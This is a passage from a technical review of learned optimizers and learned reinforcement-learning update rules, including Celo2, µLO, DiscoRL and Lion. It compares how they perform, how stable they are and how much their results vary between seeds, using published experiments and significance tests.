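Dividing the updates in such layers by $n$ fixes this by keeping $\Delta h$ the same at every width. The division is part of a scheme called the maximal update parametrization, or µP, which also sets the scale of the initial weights and of the network's output. Researchers developed µP for hand-designed optimizers. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) worked out the corresponding scaling for two learned-optimizer designs, then meta-trained rules with it. On networks wider than those used in meta-training, these rules did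 substantially better than rules of the same design without the scaling.

They also did better on networks five times deeper than those in meta-training, and on runs 25 times longer. Neither improvement follows from the argument about width, and the researchers describe both as surprising.

### Fixing the size of the step

Celo2 deals with the size of the update more directly. Its small network outputs one number for each weight, and the optimizer then rescales the outputs for a whole matrix together. If $u$ holds the outputs for a matrix of $N$ weights, the change is

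$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)},\qquad \mathrm{rms}(u)=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2}\,,$$

apart from weight decay. The user chooses the step size $\eta$ and its schedule, so meta-training determines only the direction of the update.

If an unfamiliar task makes all the outputs for a matrix a thousand times too large, the division cancels the error. Every step changes the matrix by exactly $\eta$ in root-mean-square terms. The total change over a run therefore can't exceed the sum of the step sizes, which a user can calculate before training starts. The rule can still produce updates in a bad direction, and a user can still set $\eta$ too high.

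Moudgil and colleagues used persistent evolution strategies to meta-train this rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of 8-by-8-pixel images. Its predecessor, Celo, learned the step-size schedule as well as the update rule, and they attribute Celo's failure on large tasks to the learned schedule.

The full version of Celo2 includes other hand-designed parts. It makes the update to a weight matrix roughly orthogonal, as Muon does, before rescaling it, and it uses AdamW to update embeddings (the weights that represent each token) and one-dimensional sets of weights. A simpler version without these parts also trained a 124-million-parameter language model stably.

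The full version trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as many as the networks in its meta-training had, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW or VeLO. On a vision transformer, it stayed stable for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest meta-training runs. It also matched VeLO's final validation loss there in about half the steps.

This is strong evidence that a learned rule can work far outside its meta-training, but weaker evidence that anyone could have known so in advance, because the researchers chose many details of the design by testing them on a 30-million-parameter language model. On that model, a simplified version reached a loss of 3.812 with the rescaling in both meta-training and use, 3.961 without it, and 3.992 when it was added only after meta-training. Halving the width of the small network raised the loss to 4.128, and leaving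 out the random rescaling of weights during meta-training raised it to 4.417. By comparison, the seed-to-seed standard deviation for a model of similar size with a hand-designed rule was about 0.003. Seemingly minor choices in meta-training therefore had large effects on a distant task, and the researchers say that generalization is sensitive to them.

At 124 million parameters, the better of two Celo2 variants reached a final loss of 3.35588 and Muon reached 3.35636. The gap of about 0.0005 is smaller than the usual variation between seeds, so it doesn't show which optimizer is better.

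Because Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, it also has to be searched for. The search tried seven values on each task, and the best was 0.000464 for the 30-million-parameter language model, 0.0002 for 124 million and 0.00002 for 1.3 billion. As a rough test of extrapolation, a power law through the first two points predicts about 0.00005 for the largest model, 2.5 times the best value found. AdamW's best learning rates for the same models were 0.01976, 0.0048 and 0.0002, and the same calculation predicts 0.00046 for the largest, 2.3 times the best value found. The comparison is crude because batch size and the amount of data per parameter also changed between the models, but it gives no reason to think that Celo2's step size is harder to forecast than AdamW's.

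### Combining old gradients

Celo2 fixes the size of the update but leaves the direction free. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, limited both. Their rule stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time, such as the latest step, the step before it, the two before that and so on. It divides the weights into groups of at most 256. For each group, a small network chooses how to mix the stored averages $S_h$:

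$$\Delta\theta=-s\sum_h a_h S_h,\qquad a_h\ge0,\quad \sum_h a_h=1,\quad 0<s<2 .$$

The update is a weighted average of earlier gradients, multiplied by a number less than 2, so it can never be more than twice as long as the longest stored average.

Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours and used only 160-step runs of networks with fewer than 9,000 parameters. The researchers then used the frozen rule for 250,000 steps on two small language models, BERT-Tiny and GPT-Tiny. They used three seeds per model, and none of the runs diverged. When applied to all the weights, the rule had a lower average loss than Adam on BERT-Tiny (3.544 against 3.736) and a slightly higher one on GPT-Tiny (4.199 against 4.185).

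They also report that the rule matched Adam on BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters, when Adam handled the embeddings and the output layer. Both optimizers ended with an average loss of 7.410, about twice their loss on BERT-Tiny, which has one twenty-fifth as many parameters. This suggests that neither optimizer trained the larger model properly, so the tie is weak evidence that the rule works at that size.

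### The spread between seeds

Choi and colleagues used three seeds for each optimizer on twelve tasks, which makes it possible to compare how much the results vary. The twelve were the two language models, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and nine graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations. "Fixed" Adam has its standard learning rate of 0.001 throughout. "Tuned" Adam and AdamW have settings chosen separately for each task. These are the means and standard deviations on three of the tasks, where lower is better for loss and higher is better for accuracy:

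| Optimizer | BERT-Tiny, loss | GPT-Tiny, loss | Vision transformer, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| µLO | 3.808 ± 0.246 | 4.543 ± 0.032 | 20.46 ± 0.37 |
| Celo2 | 5.162 ± 0.209 | 4.540 ± 0.028 | 15.88 ± 0.22 |
| VeLO | 3.846 ± 0.034 | 4.229 ± 0.028 | 35.20 ± 1.38 |
| Gradient-history rule, all weights | 3.755 ± 0.187 | 4.330 ± 0.027 | 31.15 ± 0.23 |
| Fixed Adam | 3.781 ± 0.033 | 4.285 ± 0.026 | 25.36 ± 3.14 |
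| Tuned Adam | 3.636 ± 0.194 | 4.270 ± 0.029 | 32.40 ± 1.27 |
| Tuned AdamW | 3.778 ± 0.033 | 4.306 ± 0.035 | 33.49 ± 1.40 |

The learned optimizers were not consistently more variable than Adam. On BERT-Tiny, µLO and Celo2 were six or seven times as variable as fixed Adam, but VeLO varied no more than fixed Adam, and tuned Adam varied almost as much as Celo2. On GPT-Tiny, all the standard deviations were close together. On the vision transformer, fixed Adam was the most variable, with a standard deviation almost 14 times that of the gradient-history rule.

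Three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For fixed Adam on BERT-Tiny, the interval is 0.017 to 0.21.

The usual way to compare two spreads is an F-test, which looks at the ratio of the two variances (the squares of the standard deviations). With three seeds, the mathematics is simple. A variance estimated from three normally distributed results follows an exponential distribution. If two optimizers have the same true variance, the chance that the first estimate is more than $x$ times the second is

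$$P\!\left(\frac{s_1^2}{s_2^2}>x\right)=\int_0^\infty e^{-b}\,e^{-xb}\,db=\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

Either optimizer could be the more variable one, so the chance of a ratio this large in either direction is $2/(1+x)$, which equals 5% when $x=39$. One standard deviation must therefore be more than 6.2 times the other to pass the test.

On BERT-Tiny, the variance of µLO is about 56 times that of fixed Adam, and the variance of Celo2 is about 40 times, so both just pass. Tuned Adam narrowly fails at about 35 times. The variance ratio between tuned Adam and tuned AdamW is also about 35, although both are hand-designed. On the vision transformer, the variance of fixed Adam is about 186 times that of the gradient-history rule, so the difference passes easily, but in the opposite direction.

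These are only a few of the 50 possible comparisons between a learned optimizer and fixed Adam across the twelve tasks, counting two versions of the gradient-history rule on the language models. If all the true variances were equal, we would expect about 2.5 comparisons to differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Six do, with fixed Adam steadier in two and the learned optimizer steadier in four. Three of those four use the same three Adam runs on the vision transformer, so they aren't independent evidence. The simplest correction for making 50 comparisons raises the required variance ratio to about 2,000, and the largest observed is 204.

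On the graph networks, the learned optimizers had a smaller standard deviation than Adam in 30 of 36 comparisons when Adam's settings were fixed, and in 22 of 36 when they were tuned. Adam's settings therefore affect the result, and a fair comparison has to include the tuning that a real user would do.

BERT-Tiny runs may tend to end at one of two levels rather than follow a normal distribution. If two of the tuned Adam runs had ended near 3.75 and the third near 3.41, their mean and standard deviation would match those in the table. The 250,000-step runs also fit this pattern. With the gradient-history rule on all the weights, the average was 3.544 and the standard deviation 0.201, and the rule beat Adam with two of the three seeds. Two runs near 3.43 and one near 3.78 would produce these figures. If this is right, some of the large standard deviations come from runs that did unusually well,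 and a planner would want to know how often each level occurs.

On several tasks, learned optimizers were not far more erratic than Adam, which counts against the idea that they always are. However, the data can't show that the two are equally steady. If a learned optimizer's standard deviation were three times Adam's, a comparison with three seeds each would detect the difference only about 19% of the time, because the measured variances would have to differ by a factor of 39. With ten seeds each, the required factor falls to about 4, and the chance of detection rises to nearly 90%.

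The comparison also includes only one trained copy of each learned optimizer, so it can't be used to measure how much results vary between repeated meta-training runs. Choi and colleagues meta-trained a second rule, which groups the weights differently. Its average accuracy on the nine graph tasks was 76.51%, compared with 76.44% for the first. The similar accuracies are encouraging, but they come from only two rules.

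### Why Celo2 does badly in one paper and well in another

Celo2 beat tuned AdamW in its developers' tests, but Choi and colleagues found that it did much worse than untuned Adam on BERT-Tiny and had the lowest accuracy of any optimizer in the vision transformer comparison. The step size is the most likely reason, although nobody has tested this.

Unlike Moudgil and colleagues, Choi and colleagues did not search for a new step size on each task. For their two language models, which had 4.4 million and 6.9 million parameters, they used the published settings for a model with 30 million. Celo2's best step size had fallen as models grew, so the smaller models may have needed a larger one. For the vision transformer and the graph networks, Choi and colleagues kept the step size at 0.001 throughout. On a larger vision transformer, Celo2's developers had found that a step size about 22 times smaller,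 0.000046, worked best, and they had reduced it to zero over the run. In their tests, 0.001 was the top of the range and generally too high.

Celo2's rescaling makes a constant step size especially risky. When successive gradients disagree, Adam's running average shrinks towards zero, so Adam takes smaller steps. Celo2's small network might also produce smaller outputs, but dividing by $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ scales them back up. Every matrix therefore keeps moving by the full $\eta$ even when there is little useful signal, and cannot settle until the schedule lowers $\eta$. This may also be why Celo2's best step sizes for language models were 10 to 43 times smaller than AdamW's best learning rates. Setting both to 0.001 is not a fair comparison, because Celo2 then takes much larger steps.

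The step size may not fully explain these results. µLO also had no tuning for these tasks, and it did badly on GPT-Tiny and the vision transformer but had the highest accuracy among the learned optimizers on five of the nine graph tasks. Repeating Celo2's vision transformer runs with its usual seven step sizes and a decaying schedule would show how much of its poor result comes from the settings.

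## Learned update rules in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own data, so changing the update rule also changes the data that later updates learn from. When a learned optimizer trains on a fixed set of images or text, it can take bad steps, but the data stay the same. DiscoRL, the best-known learned rule in reinforcement learning, still trains agents to high average scores on a wide range of games. In small outside tests, its results varied between random seeds about as much as those of a standard algorithm, but some runs failed in ways one would not expect from the averages.

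### Why changing the rule changes the data

Let $x$ be a batch of experience, meaning the situations an agent met, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Let $u_\phi(\theta,x)$ be the change that the rule then makes to the weights, and $p_\theta(x)$ the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ collects that batch. On average, the next weights are $\theta+\mathbb{E}[u_\phi(\theta,x)]$. Their derivative with respect to the current weights is

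$$I+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial u_\phi}{\partial\theta}\right]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[u_\phi\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big)^{\top}\right].$$

The first two terms also occur in ordinary training. The third occurs because the agent's weights affect which experiences it is likely to have, so it vanishes when the data come from a fixed set. This term can damp errors as well as amplify them, since an agent that starts making a mistake also collects evidence that the behavior is mistaken. An update is dangerous when it stops the agent from collecting the evidence it needs.

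DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, is designed to test for this danger. The agent moves down a grid and reaches a reward only if it moves right at every step, and each step to the right carries a small penalty. At a depth of 12, an agent that moves at random succeeds on average once in 4,096 attempts, so it has a 95% chance of finding the reward at least once in 12,000 attempts. If early updates lower its chance of moving right at each step from 50% to 40%, its chance of finding the reward in those 12,000 attempts drops to 18%.

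Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran this test with Disco103, the version of DiscoRL that its developers released. Agents trained with Disco103 found the reward in 11 of 15 runs, whereas random movement should find it in about 14. Agents trained with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, found it in all 15. But A2C also had trouble at a depth of 14, where its agents found the reward in 12 of 15 runs but had a success rate of zero at the end of training.

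### From adjustable discounts to a whole rule

The modern line of work began with rules that people had mostly written. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) took a standard algorithm and let an outer loop adjust two of its numbers, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, while the agent was learning. The discount $\gamma$ makes a reward $k$ steps in the future count for $\gamma^k$ of its value, and $\lambda$ determines how much the agent relies on its own predictions of later reward. After each update, the method measured the agent's performance on new experience and differentiated through the update to calculate how the two numbers had affected it. This gave the best results at the time on 57 Atari games.

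Changing even one adjustable number can have a large effect. If an agent earns 1 point per step for ever, its discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 200 at $\gamma=0.995$. Raising the discount factor by half a per cent therefore leaves the agent's learned predictions at half their correct values. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent's network the current values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as inputs. They also simplified the meta-gradient by dropping most of the effect that earlier updates have on later ones. Their formula treats the experience as given, so it also leaves out the third term above.

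Learned Policy Gradient replaced nearly the whole update rule with a learned one, and Oh and colleagues (2020) traced its instability to several causes. The rule started out random, which often made agents diverge or choose the same action every time, and the meta-gradients then exploded. The outer loop therefore restarted any agent whose policy had become deterministic. These restarts happened a few times early in meta-training and then stopped. Environments that needed different learning rates also required conflicting changes to the shared rule, so a separate procedure tuned the learning rate for each environment.

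The hardest part was learning what the agent should predict. When the researchers supplied an ordinary estimate of future reward instead, meta-training was stable without extra terms but produced a worse rule.

No theorem guarantees that the predictions of such a rule settle down, as one does for the textbook method in simple cases. They did settle in a test on 128 grid worlds, where two different random starting points led to almost identical predictions. Results were less consistent on Atari, where the rule beat A2C on *Tutankham* but learned slowly on *Breakout* and got stuck early on *Yars' Revenge*. Oh and colleagues also chose the best rule and its settings by their scores on two of the Atari games, so the Atari results are not a fully independent test of transfer from toy environments.

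### How DiscoRL works

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025, *Nature*) describes DiscoRL. As in the earlier rule, the agent produces a policy $\pi_\theta$ and predictions to which the designers assign no meaning. These predictions are now of two kinds, $y_\theta(s)$ for a situation and $z_\theta(s,a)$ for an action in that situation. The agent also makes predictions with a fixed meaning, including an ordinary estimate of future reward, so people still wrote part of the rule.

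The learned part is a neural network called the meta-network. It takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, together with the agent's own outputs, and produces a target for the policy and for each undefined prediction. The agent then changes its weights to reduce

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y\,\|\,y_\theta)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat z\,\|\,z_\theta)+L_{\text{aux}},$$

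where the hats mark the targets, which stay fixed during the update, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers the predictions with a fixed meaning.

This form limits the damage a strange target can do. The agent's network scores each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the first term with respect to the score of action $a$ is $\pi_\theta(a)-\hat\pi(a)$, which always lies between $-1$ and 1. In Learned Policy Gradient, $\hat\pi$ was a number that multiplied the gradient and had no upper limit. A bad target in DiscoRL can still push the agent in the wrong direction.

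The meta-network is fairly large. In *disco-103*, the developer asystemoffields, who adapted the released rule to another programming framework, counts 754,778 meta-parameters. The network also has a memory that lasts for the agent's whole life, so the same experience can lead to different targets early and late in training.

The outer loop finds the meta-parameters by running a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. It measures each agent's performance after its updates and differentiates back through the 20 most recent ones. This window slides forward as the agents keep learning. The gradient leaves out effects that take longer than 20 updates to appear, which is the usual truncation bias.

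In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) reran the discovery procedure on a small scale. Each update used 280 new steps of experience, so a window of 20 updates covered 5,600 steps, a small fraction of an agent's lifetime of 100,000 to a million steps. In the original DiscoRL, agents lived for 20 to 200 million steps before the outer loop replaced them with new ones. Without these replacements, all the agents would eventually be late in training, and the rule would no longer be trained on agents that were just starting to learn.

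### What each stabiliser prevents

An agent's contribution to the meta-gradient is proportional to its advantages, which measure how much better its actions turned out than predicted. A game that awards thousands of points at a time produces advantages thousands of times larger than a game that awards one, so it would dominate the meta-gradient. Oh and colleagues therefore normalised the advantages to remove the effect of the scoring units.

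The agents' meta-gradients still differ greatly in size, because some agents' results respond far more strongly to $\phi$ than others'. So each agent has its own copy of Adam, and the outer loop averages the steps from these copies instead of the raw meta-gradients. Suppose one agent's meta-gradient for a meta-parameter is steadily 1,000 and another's is steadily $-1$. The plain average is about 500, so the first agent would determine the update. Adam's step size doesn't depend on the constant scale of the gradient, so separate copies produce steps of equal length in opposite directions, which cancel.

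Giving each agent its own copy of Adam also limits the effect of exploding gradients. At Adam's default settings, one isolated spike moves a meta-parameter by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate in a single step. Adam's running average of gradients carries the spike into later steps, so the total movement can reach about 32 times the learning rate. In a population of 32 agents, like Gaspard's, averaging the agents' updates reduces this to at most about one learning rate in total. However, the affected agent then loses its influence for a while, because the spike also stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients. After a spike a thousand times the usual size, that average takes about 7,000 meta-updates to return to normal.

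The undefined predictions can also collapse. They have no meaning at first, and a half-trained rule can drive them to the same value in every situation, so that they give the meta-network no useful information. An entropy term in the meta-objective counteracts this. Entropy is zero when a distribution puts all its weight on one value and high when it spreads the weight over many, so the term favours rules that keep the predictions varied.

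Finally, a penalty on overly aggressive policy targets helps the agent keep collecting data on all its actions. If an agent chooses equally often between two actions, the gap $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\hat\pi)$ between its policy and the target is 0.02 for a target of 60% and 40%, and 2.8 for a target of 99.9% and 0.1%. An agent that moved all the way to the second target would try the less likely action only once in a thousand choices, so if the target was wrong, the agent would take a long time to find out.

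Oh and colleagues used similar measures in Learned Policy Gradient in 2020. Meta-training tended to become very unstable when they removed the entropy term for predictions or the penalty on large targets. These terms apply only during meta-training, so once the rule is frozen, nothing penalises large targets on an unfamiliar task.

### Scores, transfer and the choice of training games

The outer loop first discovered a rule called Disco57 on the 57 Atari games. New agents trained with Disco57 on the same games scored 13.86, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human tester, which was higher than with any earlier rule. Disco57 also worked without changes on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that were not used to discover it. Adding those collections to the training set produced a stronger rule, Disco103, which the team tested on other unseen environments such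 as the games *Crafter* and *NetHack*.

Rules improved as the number and variety of training environments grew, and a rule discovered only on grid worlds did poorly on Atari. Anyone planning a discovery run can therefore expect that more, and more varied, environments should help, but can't forecast a particular score from this pattern. The small 2020 study had found that the type of environment matters as well as the number, since adding simple chains of choices with a reward only at the end considerably improved transfer to Atari.

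Disco57 also kept working when Oh and colleagues changed the agent's network size and hyperparameters, including with agents much larger than those used for discovery. This is evidence that a learned rule can work outside the exact conditions of its meta-training.

The Atari score can't show how often runs fail because it is an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. The score would be the same however badly the lowest quarter turned out.

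Oh and colleagues evaluated the rule with only two seeds per Atari game. Over 57 games, this gives a good estimate of the average but almost no information about the spread between seeds on any one game. In an F-test with two runs per rule, one standard deviation has to be about 25 times the other for the difference to be significant, compared with 6.2 times for three runs. If one rule's spread exceeded the other's by the same factor on every game, pooling two seeds from each of the 57 games would be enough to detect a factor of about 1.3. This test needs paired runs of a hand-designed algorithm on the same games.

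The published scores describe one finished Disco57 and one finished Disco103, so they don't show how much the rule itself would differ if the outer loop started from another seed. The team made the entire discovery process deterministic, so repeating it with the same settings should give the same rule, but another seed could still give a different one. Gaspard says discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, so ten more discoveries would occupy those machines for 25 days.

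### Tests by outsiders

Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), the code release accompanying the article, contains the weights of Disco103 and a program for discovering new rules. Reusing the frozen rule takes little compute. The version by asystemoffields catches the ball 99% of the time after 1,000 updates in Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball.

Gaspard used the procedure to discover a new rule, GREMLIN, from 16 small games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. Discovery took 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57 needed to reach its best version. Gaspard then compared GREMLIN, Disco103 and DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, on six games that people had designed. Five agents per rule trained for 4 million steps on each game. The table gives the means and standard deviations of their final scores, where higher is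 better:

| Game | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 ± 153 | −97 ± 3.4 | −82 ± 2.9 |
| LunarLander | 47 ± 23 | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 3.5 ± 2.8 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 178 ± 139 | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Qbert | 282 ± 133 | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 189 ± 26 | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

Disco103 varied less than DQN on three of the six games and more on the other three. With five runs each, the difference is significant under an F-test only if one standard deviation is at least 3.1 times the other. Only Qbert met this threshold, with Disco103's standard deviation four times DQN's. But Disco103 scored twice as high on Qbert, and its standard deviation relative to its mean score was about 1.9 times DQN's. On LunarLander, DQN varied more, but the difference fell just short of significance. The agents were small networks that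 received the contents of the console's memory instead of images, so these results don't carry over directly to the original benchmark.

On both Space Invaders and Acrobot, each GREMLIN run either worked or failed, so almost no run scored near the average. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34. On Acrobot, where an agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a certain height, four of five agents learned to reach the goal. GREMLIN had much less meta-training than Disco103, which suggests that some of this unreliability comes from incomplete meta-training, though one GREMLIN discovery run isn't enough to confirm it.

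GREMLIN's early results were also a poor guide to its later ones. After 500,000 steps on Acrobot, its average was −499, which means almost complete failure, but four agents later succeeded. DQN's average at the same stage was −88, already close to its final −82.

### Conditions that change the result

Luo tested how Disco103, a learned rule, performs when every reward is multiplied by a constant, which leaves the best way to play unchanged. In Catch, Disco103 kept an average score of at least 0.8 (where 1 is perfect play) with rewards anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. It was much more dependable in this test than A2C, a hand-designed rule. With rewards a thousand times their normal size, Disco103 scored 0.996 and A2C scored 0.002.

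Much of this robustness depends on the meta-network's long-lived memory. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule missed the 0.8 threshold when rewards were smaller than normal. Luo also started agents on tiny rewards with a memory taken from training on huge ones. They scored 0.02 if the memory stayed fixed and 0.53 if it could adapt, compared with about 0.9 for agents with a memory from training on tiny rewards. The meta-parameters were identical in every case, so predicting what a frozen rule will do also requires knowing its memory.

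Results became uncertain near the edge of the workable range. A second set of 12 unmodified runs, using the smallest rewards and different hardware, averaged 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.91. At the largest rewards, the corresponding interval was 0.992 to 0.998.

An agent's stored experience can matter more than its update rule. Luo reversed the controls of Catch halfway through training and measured the average score from then on. The learned rule, Disco103, beat DQN by 0.52 when DQN kept learning from its last 100,000 steps, most of which now reflected the wrong controls. DQN beat Disco103 by 0.09 when it stored 28,672 steps, the same number as Disco103, and by 0.32 when it deleted its old experience at the switch. Without matching the storage, the learned rule would have seemed better at adapting, when its advantage came from storing less experience.

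The clearest failure was on full-size Atari, where Luo trained 30 agents with Disco103 on *Pong*, one of the games used to discover the rule. All 30 were still losing almost every point when training ended. After a million steps, the first layer of the network gave zero output on all 18 test images, so no information about the screen reached the rest of the agent. Given the rule's record on Atari, the short training and Luo's own set-up are more likely causes than the rule itself, but nobody has isolated the fault. The rule's average score on the 57 games did not predict this result.

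Predictions get even harder when two agents learn in the same environment, because each agent's updates change the other's data. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired agents trained by Disco103 with partners that were also learning. In a navigation task, teams trained by MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent algorithm, were ahead after 131,080 steps, but Disco103's teams led by 0.087 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.160) after eight times as many steps.

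A higher team score did not always mean that an agent had learned a skill it could use without its trained partner. In the short navigation runs, Disco103's teams improved by 1.07 points, but when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its original, untrained partner, the pair scored 0.12 points lower than before training.

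## Update rules written as formulas or code

When a search for an update rule returns a formula or a short program, reading it can show how far a weight can move in a single step or whether the rule uses a particular input. Reading it is much less help in predicting a whole training run, which also depends on the task and the random seed. In one recent experiment, a rule written in readable code trained a simulated robot arm to do its task with one seed but failed completely with two others.

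### Lion, a formula found by program search

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched through short programs and found an optimizer that they named Lion. It fits on three lines:

$$c_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,$$
$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t)+\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big),$$
$$m_t=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t .$$

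Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and by default $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$.

Several facts follow from the formula alone. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly $\alpha$ at every step, whatever the size of its gradient, unless $c_t$ is exactly zero. Adam's steps are usually smaller than $\alpha$, so Lion needs a lower learning rate. Its developers' examples use a tenth of the usual one. If a gradient flips sign at every step, Adam moves the weight by only about $0.05\alpha$ each time, but Lion moves it back and forth by the full $\alpha$. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the sign function can cause convergence problems in some models.

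The formula also limits the size of the weights. After one step, a weight's size is at most $(1-\alpha\lambda)|\theta|+\alpha$, so a weight whose size is above $1/\lambda$ shrinks. With $\lambda=10$, which the developers used for one image model, a weight that starts between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ stays in that range.

The search began with a population of 1,000 programs, all of them AdamW. In each cycle it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered a line in the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest one. The search scored each program on small training tasks that took up to 20 minutes on one chip. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but most did the same thing as another program, so only 20,000 to 30,000 had to run. Five searches, and another round starting from the best program so far, took about 3,000 TPU-days. A random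 search through more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

The searches themselves were hard to predict. They eventually reached a point after which programs kept improving on the small tasks but got worse on larger ones. In a set of 50 searches, half reached this point early and others much later, and those that reached it later tended to find rules that generalised better. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger before choosing one.

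The winning program was not readable at first. By the end of a search, about 70% of a program's lines typically had no effect on its output, and software could delete these. People then removed an arcsine and a limit on the gradient after finding that results got no worse without them, and recognised that three lines together computed a sign. They also merged two running averages into one. The constants for these averages, 0.899 and 1.109, multiply to about 0.997, which means averaging over roughly 330 steps. Rounding them to 0.9 and 1.1 gives the published 0.99, or about 100 steps. The published Lion is therefore not quite the rule that the search found, and we can't tell from the formula whether the difference matters.

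The developers learned other facts about Lion only by running it. One image classifier reached 79.5% accuracy with Lion and 78.9% with AdamW. When the developers replaced Lion's two constants with a single one, accuracy fell to 78.2%, whether they chose 0.9 or 0.99. On a data set of books, Lion's speed advantage over AdamW grew from 1.5 times to 2 times as the language model grew from 336 million to 731 million parameters. On models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a much larger data set, Lion's perplexity was no different from that of Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer, although anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected a large gain.

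Reading a rule's formula can also point to a likely weakness. The search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) independently found a rule that combines signs with terms like Adam's. Its two running averages cover about 7 and 16 steps, compared with 10 and 1,000 in Adam. The search scored programs on runs of only 500 steps, so the short averages may be a form of the short-horizon bias that truncated meta-training causes. The paper calls for tests on longer runs.

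### Rules proposed by a language model

A language model can suggest whole programs instead of random edits, so researchers need to test far fewer candidates. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini a description of the update rule's inputs, along with the code and score of an existing rule. The model replied with its reasoning and a new program. Software then trained an agent with that program, returned the score or an error message, and prompted the model for another.

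In one published exchange, the model was redesigning part of PPO, the drift function, which limits how far an update can change the agent's policy. Let $r$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ its advantage. The agent tries to increase the average of

$$r A-f(r,A),$$

where $f$ is the drift function. In PPO, $f$ cancels any further gain once a good action's $r$ passes 1.2. This starting rule scored 0.970. The model's first proposal caused an error, and a corrected version scored 0.975. The next two scored 0.941 and 0.630.

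A reader can use calculus to see how these programs differ, but nobody could have calculated their scores this way. For a good action, the penalty in the 0.975 version cancels at most about 60% of the gain, so it slows policy changes without stopping them. The penalty in the 0.630 version cancels the whole gain at $r\approx1.07$, so the policy changes much less per update.

Under a theorem in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022), an algorithm of this type always improves and eventually reaches the best policy if $f$ is never negative and both $f$ and its slope are zero at $r=1$. All these programs meet the conditions, including the one that scored 0.630, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them either. It also assumes that each update finds the exact maximum, whereas real agents take a few gradient steps towards it.

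### Networks, formulas and proposals compared

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of producing the same learned component. First, they trained a neural network, mostly with evolution strategies. In distillation, they trained a second network to imitate the first, using either a network of the same size or one with layers half as wide. In symbolic distillation, they used an evolutionary search to fit a formula to the first network's outputs. Finally, they asked the language model for the component. Lion's developers had searched for formulas directly, but Goldie and colleagues did not, because testing tens of thousands of candidates takes too much compute in reinforcement learning.

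They trained most of the components either on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or on four simplified Atari games. They then tested the components on ten environments, with 16 seeds each.

For the drift function, the language model's programs did worst in the training environments and best outside them, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For a simple optimizer with eight inputs, its programs did best both in the training environments and outside them. But for OPEN, a learned optimizer with 20 inputs, its programs and the fitted formulas failed badly. For a version of OPEN with a memory, the language model's program beat the neural network outside the training environments, but the program was almost the same as Adam, its starting point. Same-size distillation sometimes improved transfer a little, though it did poorly on the version of OPEN with a memory.

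The language model needed a good starting rule, so the researchers could not use the model for Learned Policy Gradient, which has no obvious hand-written counterpart. Its optimizers also used a learning rate that people had tuned for the starting rule in each environment. For plain gradient descent, these rates ranged from 0.00025 to 1.17. Part of the good transfer therefore came from tuning on the test environments, which the neural optimizers did not have. The researchers also meta-trained each method with only one seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

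Goldie and colleagues rated the language model's programs as easy to interpret, the fitted formulas as moderately easy, and the networks as hard. These ratings are subjective, but a reader could see that at least one of the formulas can't work before running it. The formula fitted to OPEN after training on Ant gives every weight an update of $-0.00041$ plus a random number. The gradient affects only the size of the random part, by less than a third, and the formula doesn't use the gradient's sign. The updates therefore don't depend on whether increasing a weight would raise or lower the loss.

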